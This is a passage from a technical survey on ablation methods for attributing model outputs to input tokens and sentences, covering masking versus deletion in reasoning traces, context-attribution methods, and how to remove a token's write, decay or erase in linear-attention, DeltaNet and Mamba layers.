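Suppose the ablated sentence occupies positions 41 to 70. The first 40 tokens come before it, so neither operation changes their vectors. When the sentence is masked, token 71 attends to the first 40 tokens and to itself, and the softmax divides the weight among these 41 tokens. After deletion, it attends to the same 41 tokens, with the same vectors, but its position is now 41. The same reasoning applies to every later token and, layer by layer, to the whole network. In a pure transformer, masking a sentence everywhere is therefore the same computation as deleting its tokens while the others keep their old position numbers. (In layers with a sliding window, the masked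 tokens also still take up room in the window.)

This leaves three practical differences:

- **Positions.** Deletion moves the later text closer to the problem statement, by about 29 tokens for an average sentence in these traces. Such a shift made almost no difference in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on outdated records.
- **Token boundaries.** Because deletion can change how the neighbouring text splits into tokens, a token-by-token comparison needs an alignment step. Wei and colleagues found that the one in the published code for *Thought Anchors* often failed, and replaced it.
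- **The start of the next sentence.** If only later tokens are blocked, the last token of the masked sentence still attends to its own sentence. The model uses this token to predict the first word of the next sentence, so that prediction doesn't change. After deletion, the prediction comes from the end of the preceding sentence. The first word can matter a lot, as when it is "Wait".

Masking and deletion also both leave later sentences referring to text the model can no longer access. "Wait, but earlier I thought it would be 20 bits" is just as odd when the earlier claim is masked as when it is deleted. Bogdan and colleagues list this kind of unfamiliar input as a limitation of masking, but deletion has it too. The table compares both operations with resampling.

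| | Masking | Deletion | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later text | Stays the same | Stays the same | The model writes it again |
| Positions of later tokens | Stay the same | Move up | Depend on the new text |
| Comparison with the original | Token by token | Token by token, after alignment | By meaning |
| Influence through later wording | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Cost for a 144-sentence trace | 144 forward passes | 144 forward passes | 14,400 continuations |

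Resampling every sentence requires about 30 million new tokens per trace if a continuation averages 2,100 tokens, half the length of a trace. This amount of computation is the main practical reason to accept a measure that keeps the text fixed.

### Measuring the effect on the sentence the model wrote

A KL divergence also counts changes among words that the model considered but did not write. Wei and colleagues developed AttriCoT, which measures only the effect on the sentence in the trace. It divides the prompt and the trace into units, mostly at blank lines, and deletes them one at a time. For each later unit $t$, it calculates $L_t$, the mean log-probability of the unit's tokens, and fits a linear causal model:

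$$L_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{k<t} \beta_{kt}\, z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is present and 0 if it is deleted, $\beta_{kt}$ is the influence of unit $k$ on unit $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant.

In the standard version, which deletes each unit once, the regression weight for a unit is just the drop in $L_t$ when that unit is deleted. If $L_t$ is −0.5 for the full text and −0.9 without unit 3, then $\beta_{3t}$ is 0.4. A second version adds an equal number of deletions of two units at once and fits the weights to both kinds of deletion. This doubled the number of forward passes but improved the results by at most about 1%.

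Wei and colleagues evaluate a ranking of units by deleting the top-ranked ones, up to 20% of all earlier units, and recording how far the log-probability of the later unit falls. The area under the curve of these drops is larger when the ranking puts influential units first. They tested four reasoning models on five datasets. The table shows some results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

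| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| KL divergence | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Logarithm of the KL divergence | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Masking in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The two KL rows are versions of the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, but Wei and colleagues reimplemented it with deletion, as their alignment step shows. The first three rows therefore differ only in how they measure the effect of deletion, and don't compare deletion with masking. The evaluation also favours AttriCoT, because it deletes units and measures log-probability, as AttriCoT does to produce its ranking. Even so, AttriCoT's lead over the plain KL divergence is only 3% to 19% on GSM8K. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the KL divergence was marginally ahead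 for Qwen3-8B (292.4 against 291.7).

The KL divergence worked better without the logarithm on all four models. The published code for *Thought Anchors* omits the logarithm too, although the paper includes it.

Only the last row involves masking, in a very limited form. Wei and colleagues set the attention weights from the later unit to the ablated one to zero in a single layer and renormalise the rest. They pass the result through that layer's MLP and then straight to the output, skipping all the layers above. Other tokens keep the information they have already absorbed from the ablated unit. The method needs only one full forward pass, but we can infer little from its low score about masking in every layer.

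### Removing passages from a prompt

Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a prompt a model used for its answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random combinations of passages and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model to the results with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and uses each passage's weight as its score.

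Removing random combinations of passages can reveal influence that removing one passage at a time misses. Suppose either of two passages is enough for the model to give the answer, and each is independently removed half the time. The model always gives the answer when the first passage is present, but only half the time when it is absent. An ordinary regression would give the first passage a weight of 0.5, whereas removing it alone would show no effect.

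AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), needs no removals once trained. It learns one weight per attention head so that the weighted attention from the answer to a passage predicts the effect of removing that passage. In the paper's tests, AT2 did better than a gradient method and a plain average of attention weights, both for passages and for earlier reasoning steps. Even when it has to recompute attention weights, it takes less than half the time of a forward pass. Using AT2's scores to discard less important passages improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, more than using scores from a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

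Xu and colleagues compared both methods with Sightline on inputs to program prompts. The table gives the ranges for the three transformers, and its last column shows the share of unused inputs each method could rule out when its threshold was set to miss about 1% of used inputs.

| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC with two extra copies | Unused inputs ruled out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 77.5–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 14.1–18.9 |
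| ContextCite | 76.6–78.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 15.8–18.8 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–96.7 | 15.2–37.7 |
| Sightline | 84.1–86.7 | 99.0–99.8 | 58.5–65.6 |

Removing text in random combinations, as ContextCite does, helped when the content was duplicated, but not overall. AT2 handled duplicates better than the removals it learns to predict did, presumably because the model still attends to an input when copies of it exist.

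AT2's lower overall accuracy comes partly from its training target, the effect of removing an input, because an input can reach the output even if removing it doesn't change the output much. When Xu and colleagues trained AT2's features on their own labels, its macro-F1 rose to between 75.8 and 81.0 across their four models, still below Sightline's. They designed Sightline for this task, so the results may not carry over to questions about long documents, for which others developed ContextCite and AT2.

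### Recent uses on reasoning models

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) use sentence masking in *OBC-Prune* to decide which weights to keep when compressing a model. They take one correct and one incorrect trace for each of 128 problems that the model solves only some of the time. They measure each sentence's importance by masking it and averaging the resulting KL divergence over all later tokens. Important sentences in correct traces count for more in the compression, and those in incorrect traces count for less. The researchers note that masking, unlike deletion, needs no alignment between two texts.

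*OBC-Prune* also subtracts the average score of all earlier sentences, on the grounds that an early sentence can affect more tokens. But the score is already an average over the later tokens, so having more later tokens does not raise it. Wei and colleagues found the opposite bias in a similar average, which often rose steeply towards the end of a trace. Influence is mostly short-range, so an early sentence's average includes many distant tokens that it barely affects. Wei and colleagues corrected for this by giving nearby units more weight. The scores from *OBC-Prune* are therefore hard to compare between early and late sentences.

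Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, delete important sentences to make published traces less useful for training other models. They choose sentences by the type of step and by how much attention each receives from certain heads, without masking anything. They delete the sentences after the model has finished, so its answer can't change, and measure what another model learns from the shortened trace.

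The models in these reasoning studies are all transformers without recurrent layers, and most are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. There appears to be no published use of sentence masking on a reasoning model with recurrent layers, where a masked sentence could still affect later tokens through the recurrent state.

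## Removing a token from a running state: linear attention, decay and the delta rule

Softmax attention keeps the key and value of every past token, so a researcher can mask any one token. A linear-attention layer merges past tokens into a recurrent state of fixed size. The state has no separate entry for each token to mask, so the researcher has to change the update that writes the token into the state.

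### From softmax attention to a running state

A softmax layer can't combine past tokens in advance, because it needs the query to work out how much weight each of them gets. As Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues explain in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), linear attention gets around this by replacing the exponential with a product of two vectors that the layer computes separately:

$$e^{q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}} \;\to\; \phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)$$

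Here $\phi$ is a fixed function, the feature map. Without the softmax denominator, the output becomes

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \big(\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)\big)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top\Big)^{\top} \phi(q_t)$$

The sum in the large brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build it up token by token. If $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, this gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

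The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state, and $k_t v_t^\top$ is the token's write. The write contains the product of each key entry with each value entry. The state stays the same size regardless of how many tokens have been processed.

No finite state can do the same exactly for softmax attention. Mongaras and Larson expand the exponential as a power series and show that, for keys of $d$ numbers, the $n$-th term gives its own recurrence with $d^n$ rows in the state. With $d = 128$, the first-order term needs 128 rows, the second 16,384 and the third about two million. The simplest linear attention keeps only the first-order term.

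### Subtracting a token exactly

Suppose the products of a query with three keys are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values are 0, 5 and 2, as in the earlier softmax example. The output is again 1.2. If the second token never writes to the state, the output falls to 0.2. The drop is exactly the token's contribution, 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the other two tokens contribute as much as before. Masking the same token in the softmax head gave 0.25, because softmax redistributed its weight to the other two.

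The score is itself the weight here, so setting it to zero removes the token. A score of minus infinity would make the output infinite, because there is no exponential to turn it into zero. Setting the token's value to zero has the same effect as setting its score to zero, so masking and value zeroing are the same intervention, as they are in sigmoid attention.

Partial suppression is also simpler in linear attention, where multiplying a score by 0.1 always shrinks the token's contribution to a tenth. In softmax attention, AtMan's multiplication of scores can raise the weight of a token with a negative score. A score in linear attention can still be negative, in which case the token subtracts a multiple of its value, and removing the token adds that amount back.

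As with the softmax formulas, all this holds only inside one layer, and measuring the effect on the prediction still takes a full run.

The exact subtraction also removes contributions that may not help the model. Cerruti and colleagues point out that a query meant to retrieve one value also picks up others with similar keys. Softmax attention limits this because the exponential exaggerates differences between scores. A token with a score of 5 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a score of 1, compared with five times in linear attention. Keys of 128 numbers must also overlap in long texts, because at most 128 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Removing an irrelevant token can therefore change the output noticeably, or even improve it, by reducing interference. Ablating a few unrelated tokens as controls would show how large this background effect is.

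### Layers that rescale their output

The original linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, kept a denominator. Its feature map is elu(x) + 1, which is always positive, so the weights can again sum to one. The layer needs a second running sum for this, $z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)$, and its output is

$$o_t = \frac{S_t^\top \phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}$$

A token now enters two sums, and the researcher can remove it from either or both. Suppose the products are 7, 2 and 1 and the values are still 0, 5 and 2. The numerator is 12, the denominator is 10 and the output is 1.2. Removing the first token from the state alone gives 12/10 = 1.2, and removing it from both sums gives 12/3 = 4.0. These match the results of value zeroing and masking, respectively, in the softmax head, so everything said about renormalisation there applies here too.

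Current layers mostly omit the denominator but normalise the result later. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer of Qwen3.5, the result of applying the query to the state passes through a normalisation, an output gate and a linear projection (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *DeltaTrace*). The normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length, which also rescales the remaining tokens' contributions.

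Suppose one token contributes (3, 0) to the reading and another contributes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the second token, the sum is (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0), so the first token's part grows from 0.6 to 1.

Removing a token from a softmax always scales the others up, but here it can also scale them down. If a third token contributes (0, −4), the sum of all three is (3, 0), and the first token's part of the normalised output is 1. Removing the third token lowers that part to 0.6. If the removed contribution points in the same direction as the sum of the rest, the normalised output doesn't change. To remove only the token's own contribution, a researcher can keep the scaling factor from the normal run, just as one can zero a softmax weight without renormalising.

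### Blocking one reader or all of them

Source ablation is easy in a recurrent layer. Setting a token's value to zero removes its write, so every later position reads a state without it.

Edge ablation is harder, because the state doesn't record which reader will use it. A changed update affects all later readers alike. To block one reader, the researcher has to go back to the form with explicit pairs of tokens, which Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write as

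$$O = (QK^\top \odot M)\, V$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $i$ of $QK^\top$ is the product of query $t$ and key $i$, and the mask $M$ sets the entries for later tokens to zero. Setting one more entry to zero blocks one edge, but linear attention was designed to avoid computing the full matrix. For a text of 4,200 tokens, it has almost nine million entries per head, even without those for later tokens. Fast implementations split the text into chunks and compute these products only within each chunk, so there is no entry to edit for an edge between tokens in different chunks.

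To remove the token for only one reading position, the researcher can use less computation by running the recurrence twice, once with the token and once without it, and letting only that position read from the second state.

### Decay

In plain linear attention, old writes stay in the state for good. Most later designs shrink the state at each token before adding the new write:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

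In RetNet, the decay $\alpha_t$ is a fixed number for each head. In Mamba-2, the layer computes the decay from the current token as a number between 0 and 1. Gated linear attention computes a separate decay for each row of the state. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form that covers these designs, in which a matrix that depends on the token multiplies the old state.

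A token now influences later positions through both its write and its decay, which changes how much of the earlier state remains. Suppose the state is a single number, 4, and a token halves it and adds 1. The new state is 3. Without the token's write it would be 2, and without its decay it would be 5. If the layer skipped the token, the state would still be 4.

Removing the write therefore lowers the result by 1, while skipping the token raises it by 1. A researcher who set only the value to zero would conclude that the token increased the state, when the token's overall effect was to reduce it.

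Xu and colleagues prove the general version for Mamba-2. Apart from a term that affects only the token's own position, the output of a head is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad K_{ts} = (C_t^\top B_s)\, \exp\Big(A \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big)\, \Delta_s$$

Here $C_t$ takes the place of the query, $B_s$ of the key and $x_s$ of the value. $A$ is a negative number, and $\Delta_r$ is the step size that the layer computes for token $r$. The exponential is the product of the decays of all tokens between the write at token $s$ and the read at token $t$.

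Removing the write of a token $s^*$ changes $o_t$ by exactly its own term, $K_{ts^*}x_{s^*}$. Removing only its decay changes $o_t$ by

$$(e^F - 1) \sum_{s < s^*} K_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad F = |A|\, \Delta_{s^*}$$

In the example, the token halves the state, so $e^F$ is 2. The earlier content contributes 2 to the result, and removing the decay adds (2 − 1) × 2 = 2, which gives 5.

The second expression doesn't contain $K_{ts^*}$, so it doesn't depend on how much the reader takes from the token itself. Suppose a token writes nothing that later queries pick up but shrinks the state to a hundredth of its size, so the 4 becomes 0.04. Removing the token's write changes nothing, but skipping the token restores the 4. Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch in a computer program, where a variable can decide what happens to other data without its value being part of the result.

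Softmax attention has no equivalent for small changes, because there the effect of a token's key also shrinks with its attention weight.

Decay also means that the effects of ablating tokens one at a time don't add up to the effect of ablating them together. If two consecutive tokens each halve a state of 8, it ends at 2. Skipping either one gives 4, an increase of 2, but skipping both gives 8, an increase of 6.

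When the decay is fixed, as in RetNet, every token shrinks the state by the same factor regardless of its content, so the decay measures distance. Removing one token's decay moves all earlier text one step closer to the tokens that follow, just as deleting a word from a transformer's prompt shifts the positions. For such a layer, removing only the write is probably the better test of what the token itself contributed. When the layer computes the decay from the token, the decay is part of the token's influence, and a full ablation has to remove it too.

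### The delta rule

Decay weakens everything in the state, or everything in some of its rows. DeltaNet instead lets a token replace what the state holds under one particular key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

The expression $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is what the old state returns for the token's key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference, multiplied by an update strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Rearranging the terms separates the two steps:

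$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

The first part erases and the second writes. If the key has length one and $\beta_t$ is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. If $\beta_t$ is 0, nothing changes.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a 2025 review, compares the delta rule with plain linear attention using a token that repeats an earlier key and value. Plain linear attention adds the value a second time, so the state returns twice the value for that key. The delta rule leaves the state unchanged because the state already returns the correct value.

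This affects ablation because removing a token's write gives a different result from skipping the token. Suppose the state holds 4 under some key, and a token replaces it with 1. Removing only the write leaves the erase in place, so the value falls from 1 to 0. Skipping the token also undoes the erase, so the value rises from 1 to 4. The table compares the cases so far, each starting from a state of 4.

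| What the token does | Normal result | Without its write | Without its decay or erase | Token skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Halves the state and adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Replaces the 4 with 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Replaces the 4 with another 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The last row shows the repeated token. Removing its write erases the stored value and makes the token look essential, while skipping the write changes nothing because the earlier copy is still there. Both results are correct, but only skipping the write shows what would have happened if the token had not been in the text.

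The delta rule's erase also changes what the state returns for other keys, unless they are perpendicular to the token's key. Suppose the state holds 4 under the key (1, 0), and a token with the key (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 1 updates it at full strength. A later query (1, 0) returns 3.16 instead of 4, because the write added 0.6 and the erase subtracted 1.44.

Later tokens also change the effect of removing a write. If everything else in the layer stays the same, each later token's decay and erase act on the difference between the original and ablated states. The later writes are the same in both runs, so they cancel out of that difference. So if a later token overwrites the same key at full strength, the removed write has no further effect on the state.

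The layer can still be written as a matrix of token pairs, but the entry for reader $t$ and source $i$ now includes the decay and erase of every token in between. Setting that entry to zero removes only the source's write. The source's decay and erase are part of the entries for earlier tokens, so no single entry represents them. Running a second state without the source, as described above, removes all of its effects for the chosen reader.

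### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear

Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a decay:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

A token in this layer can write to the state, decay it and erase from it. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer of Kimi Linear, replaces the single decay $\alpha_t$ with a separate one for each row of the state. A token can then clear some rows and preserve others, so the effect of its decay on a later query depends on which rows that query uses.

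The separate effects no longer sum to the token's total effect, because the decay and the erase multiply each other. Suppose the state is 4, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the value is 2. The new state is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Removing the write alone lowers it by 1, while removing the decay alone or the erase alone raises it by 1 each. These changes sum to +1, but skipping the token leaves the state at 4, a rise of 2. The remaining 1 appears only when both the decay and the erase are removed. Dividing the total effect among the write, the decay and the erase requires a rule for this shared part. In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues split the shared part of a product equally, which here would assign 1.5 each to the decay and the erase.

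In both Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the same number $\beta_t$ controls how much a token erases and how much it writes. Lowering it weakens both. To remove the write alone, the researcher has to leave $\beta_t$ as it is and set the value to zero. Gated DeltaNet-2, the layer that Hatamizadeh and colleagues propose, has separate gates for the two:

$$S_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big)\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^\top$$

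Here $D_t$ contains the decays, $b_t$ is the erase gate, $w_t$ is the write gate and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hatamizadeh and colleagues introduced the gates to improve the model's memory, but the design would suit ablation too, because a researcher could switch off each effect by changing one gate. They also support a variant in which the erase gate can go up to 2. At 2, the layer turns a stored 4 into −4 instead of erasing it, so switching off the erase gate could even change the sign of a later reading.

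In this design, the erase and the write still act at the same key. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) proposes letting a token erase outdated content at one address and write at another. Ablating the write would then affect different later queries than ablating the erase.

### Settings that skip a token

Skipping a token requires the update to return the old state unchanged. The settings in the table follow from the equations and do not come from a published experiment.

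| Layer | To remove only the write | To skip the token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | value = 0 | value = 0 |
| RetNet and gated linear attention | value = 0 | value = 0, all decays = 1 |
| Mamba-2 | $B$ = 0 | step size $\Delta$ = 0 |
| DeltaNet | value = 0 | $\beta$ = 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention | value = 0 | $\beta$ = 0, all decays = 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | write gate = 0 | write gate = 0, erase gate = 0, all decays = 1 |

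In Mamba-2, setting the step size $\Delta$ to zero removes both a token's write and its decay, because the write is proportional to $\Delta$ and the decay factor $e^{A\Delta}$ becomes 1. In Gated DeltaNet, setting $\beta$ to zero removes the write and the erase, but the researcher must set the decay to 1 separately.

The change has to come after the layer has computed its gates. Replacing the token's vector with zeros before the layer would usually make the key and the value zero too, which removes the write and the erase. The token would still shrink the state, though, because Gated DeltaNet passes the decay through a softplus, a function that is positive even when its input is zero. Implementations often store the logarithm of the decay, in which case the right setting is 0. Setting it to 1 would multiply the state by about 2.7.

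Removing a token from Mamba-3's state would take more than setting the step size to zero at that token. In the form that Hatamizadeh and colleagues give, each update writes both the current token and the previous one to the state. A step size of zero would therefore remove part of the previous token's contribution, and the skipped token would still enter the state one step later. The layer also rotates the keys by an amount that depends on all the tokens so far, so the researcher would have to remove the token's rotation as well.

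Skipping a token's state update in every layer should have the same effect on later positions as deleting the token from the input, provided that the recurrence is the only route between tokens and the model has no position encodings. Each later position would then read the same state as it would have without the token. But many of these layers, including Mamba's, also have a short convolution that passes information directly to the next few tokens, and skipping the state update doesn't block that route.

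Even when deletion gives the same answer, changing the gates lets a researcher restrict the ablation to certain heads or layers, and ablate the write separately from the decay and the erase. It also keeps the other tokens intact when deletion would change how the text is tokenized. The gates are ordinary inputs to the fast chunk-by-chunk algorithms, so the researcher doesn't have to process the text one token at a time.

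### What experiments have measured

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, removed the writes of single tokens from recurrent states, but only as a control. Young trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes a state as a sum of a few learned patterns, and tested whether one of these patterns could replace a token's write. At each test position, Young replaced the write in a single head with the learned pattern in one run, deleted it in a second, and replaced it with a random pattern in a third. The table gives the median KL divergence between the changed and the normal output distributions.

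| Model | Layer | Positions | Write deleted | Learned pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 1,500 | 2.82 | 2.07 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 | 1,851 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 17 | 1,500 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2-370M | 24 | 2,500 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 2.32 |

Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, while the Mamba-2 model is purely recurrent. In both, a random write did more damage than no write, so deletion is the milder intervention. Young tested only positions where the autoencoder detected a pattern, so they aren't a random sample of tokens.

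The sizes are hard to believe. A divergence of 1 or more is large for one token's write in one head, and in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, deleting a write changed the most likely next token in 63% to 70% of cases, depending on the type of pattern. Yet elsewhere Young reports a median divergence of only 0.0005 for deletions at the positions of one pattern in the same head. Young also found that deleting the writes for an entire class of 222 patterns in 20 passages raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

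A rough calculation makes the conflict clearer. One pattern in that class is active on 5.24% of tokens. If each deletion on those tokens had an effect of about 1.09 nats, the average over all tokens would be around 0.08 bits, some 16 times the rise that Young measured for the whole class. KL divergence and the rise in loss are different measures, and the two tests may not have deleted the same thing, but a gap this large still needs an explanation. The ranking of the three conditions seems more reliable than the effect sizes, but token ablation depends on the sizes.

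DeltaNet, which has no decay in the version Young tested, gave very different results. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the median divergence after deleting a write was 0.00023 over 395 positions. Replacing the write with a learned pattern gave 0.00027 and beat deletion only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. Young attributes this to the state in this model reflecting the accumulated history more than the latest write. That would make a single write matter less, but given the doubts about the larger figures, it seems unlikely to account for a difference of more than a thousandfold.

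Under Young's formula, the deletions subtract $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ but leave each token's decay and erase in place. Tokens in Qwen3.5 decay the state, erase part of it and write to it, so deleting tokens this way could have an effect of the opposite sign from skipping them. Repeating the test with $\beta_t$ set to zero and the decay set to one for those tokens would show how often the signs differ.

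Young also derived a formula for estimating such effects without another run. A small change to the state alters a later token's logit by roughly the product of three factors: the decays in between, the match between the changed key and the later query, and the match between the changed value and the token's output embedding. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained 98% of the variance for a typical pattern. But according to an appendix, Young fitted a scaling factor to the measurements for each prompt, pattern and output token, so this was not a pure prediction. When Young used the formula to choose changes in advance, it got the direction right 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. It also failed on Mamba-2 and on a larger Qwen3.5 model, so for now it can't replace an actual ablation.

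Researchers can also change the input instead of editing the state. Liang and colleagues replace the tokens they want to explain with the end-of-sequence token, measure how the probability of a fixed response changes, and divide the difference among the replaced tokens. Their method traces the change back through every update of the state, including the gates. On Qwen3.5-9B, its rankings beat those of an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion test and on 12 by another.

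Replacing a token changes the write, the decay and the erase together, so nothing of the original token remains. But if the substitute is the end-of-sequence token, a model trained on documents joined end to end may shrink its state there, which would also remove content from earlier tokens. This is another reason to test several substitutes.

If removing a distant token has no effect in a purely recurrent model, the state may have lost the token before a later position needed it. Li and colleagues converted two transformers with 3 billion parameters into models that mixed softmax and linear layers, and varied the number of softmax layers they kept. Even with a single softmax layer, scores on common-sense questions were close to the original. Scores on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding items in long texts, rose steadily as they kept more softmax layers. A researcher who finds no effect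 in a purely recurrent model should therefore check whether the model can recall the token at all.

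## Knockout experiments on Mamba

Two groups have adapted attention knockout to Mamba, a state-space architecture that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. The first group tried blocking the edge between two tokens, but the model could often still use the blocked token, so they switched to source ablation. The second group reported a year later that blocking single edges works. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from a short convolution in every Mamba block, which copies part of each token into the next three positions.

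### What a Mamba block computes

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, without attention layers or separate MLPs. Each block sends the vector $h_i$ at every position down two branches. Adapted from Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, the first steps are

$$a_i = W_a h_i, \qquad c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(\sum_{m=0}^{3} w_m a_{i-m} + b\Big), \qquad g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_i)$$

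The sum is the convolution, which combines $a_i$ with the corresponding vectors at the three previous positions, using learned weights $w_m$ and a bias $b$. SiLU then multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero.

Next comes the selective state-space step. For one channel, meaning one entry of the vector $c_i$, it is

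$$S_i = A_i S_{i-1} + B_i c_i, \qquad y_i = C_i S_i + D c_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the decay, $B_i$ controls writing to the state and $C_i$ controls reading from it. In Mamba-1, the original version, the block computes all three from $c_i$. The term $D c_i$ adds the current input to the output without passing it through the state. Finally, the block multiplies $y_i$ by the gate $g_i$, applies an output matrix $W_o$ and adds the result to the residual stream.

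Only the convolution and the recurrent state move information between positions, because the gate depends only on the current position. Mamba-2 works in much the same way, but groups its channels into heads that share a decay. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) describes Mamba-2 as deriving its decay, write and read settings directly from the block's input and normalising the result after the gate.

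### The hidden attention matrix

The recurrence can be rewritten in a form that resembles attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start with an empty state and write out every step. Apart from the $D$ term, the output at position $q$ is then a weighted sum of all inputs so far:

$$y_q = \sum_{k \le q} M_{qk}\, c_k, \qquad M_{qk} = C_q \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{q} A_j\Big) B_k$$

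This formula has the same form as the Mamba-2 formula by Xu and colleagues, with $C_q$ as the query, $B_k$ as the key and the decays of the later tokens in between. Here, though, $B_k$ includes the step size. As in linear attention, setting one entry to zero doesn't change the others.

Every channel of Mamba-1 has its own matrix. Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba-1 model that Gu and Dao released, has 5,120 channels in each of its 64 layers. That makes about 328,000 matrices, compared with 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B. The matrices within a layer differ only in their decays and step sizes, so Ali and colleagues expect them to follow a common pattern. A knockout sets the same entry to zero in all of them.

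These matrices describe only the state-space step, leaving out the convolution and SiLU before it and the gate and output matrix after it. Omitting the convolution matters most for token ablation, because $c_k$ contains information from up to four tokens.

Suppose a channel's decay is 0.5 at every token, $B$ is 1, 2 and 1 at three positions, and $C$ is 1 at the third. The matrix entries for the third position are then 0.25, 1 and 1. If $a$ is 8, 1 and 1, and a simplified convolution adds half of the previous $a$ to each value, then $c$ is 8, 5 and 1.5, ignoring SiLU. The output at the third position is 2 + 5 + 1.5 = 8.5.

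Setting the first entry to zero lowers the output to 6.5. But 4 of the 5 units at the second position also came from the first token. Without that token, $c$ would be 0, 1 and 1.5, and the output would be 2.5. The knockout therefore removed only 2 of the 6 units that the token contributed to the output.

### Why subtracting one edge failed

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to block the edge from token $k$ to reader $q$ in Mamba-2.8b by subtracting $M_{qk}c_k$ from the reader's output. In copying and factual recall tasks, the model could often still use information from the token. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the token's effect remained.

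In "Beats Music is owned by", with one token per word, the convolution copies part of "Beats" into the positions of "Music", "is" and "owned", and part of "Music" into the positions of "is", "owned" and "by". The last position can therefore get information about "Beats" from the state entries written at "Music", "is" and "owned". It also receives part of "Music" directly through the convolution, without using the state.

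Trained models do use the convolution to move information. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the convolutions in layer 39 shift names one position forward when the model completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. They used a model with 370 million parameters, the smallest Mamba that did well on this task, with an accuracy of about 96%. Their ablations also pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck for the task.

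The obvious remedy, subtracting the copies too, is difficult because SiLU comes after the convolution. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that this makes it hard to work out how much of $c_i$ came from a given token. For example, suppose a token adds 2 to the sum in the convolution and the other tokens add −1. The sum is 1, which SiLU turns into 0.73, and it isn't clear how much of the 0.73 came from the token.

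- SiLU of the token's part alone is 1.76, and SiLU of the rest is −0.27. These add up to 1.49 instead of 0.73.
- Removing the token's part lowers the output from 0.73 to −0.27, a difference of 1.00.
- If the sigmoid factor stays at its normal value of 0.73, the token contributes 1.46 and the rest −0.73. These do add up to 0.73, but the sigmoid would not keep this value if the token were really gone.

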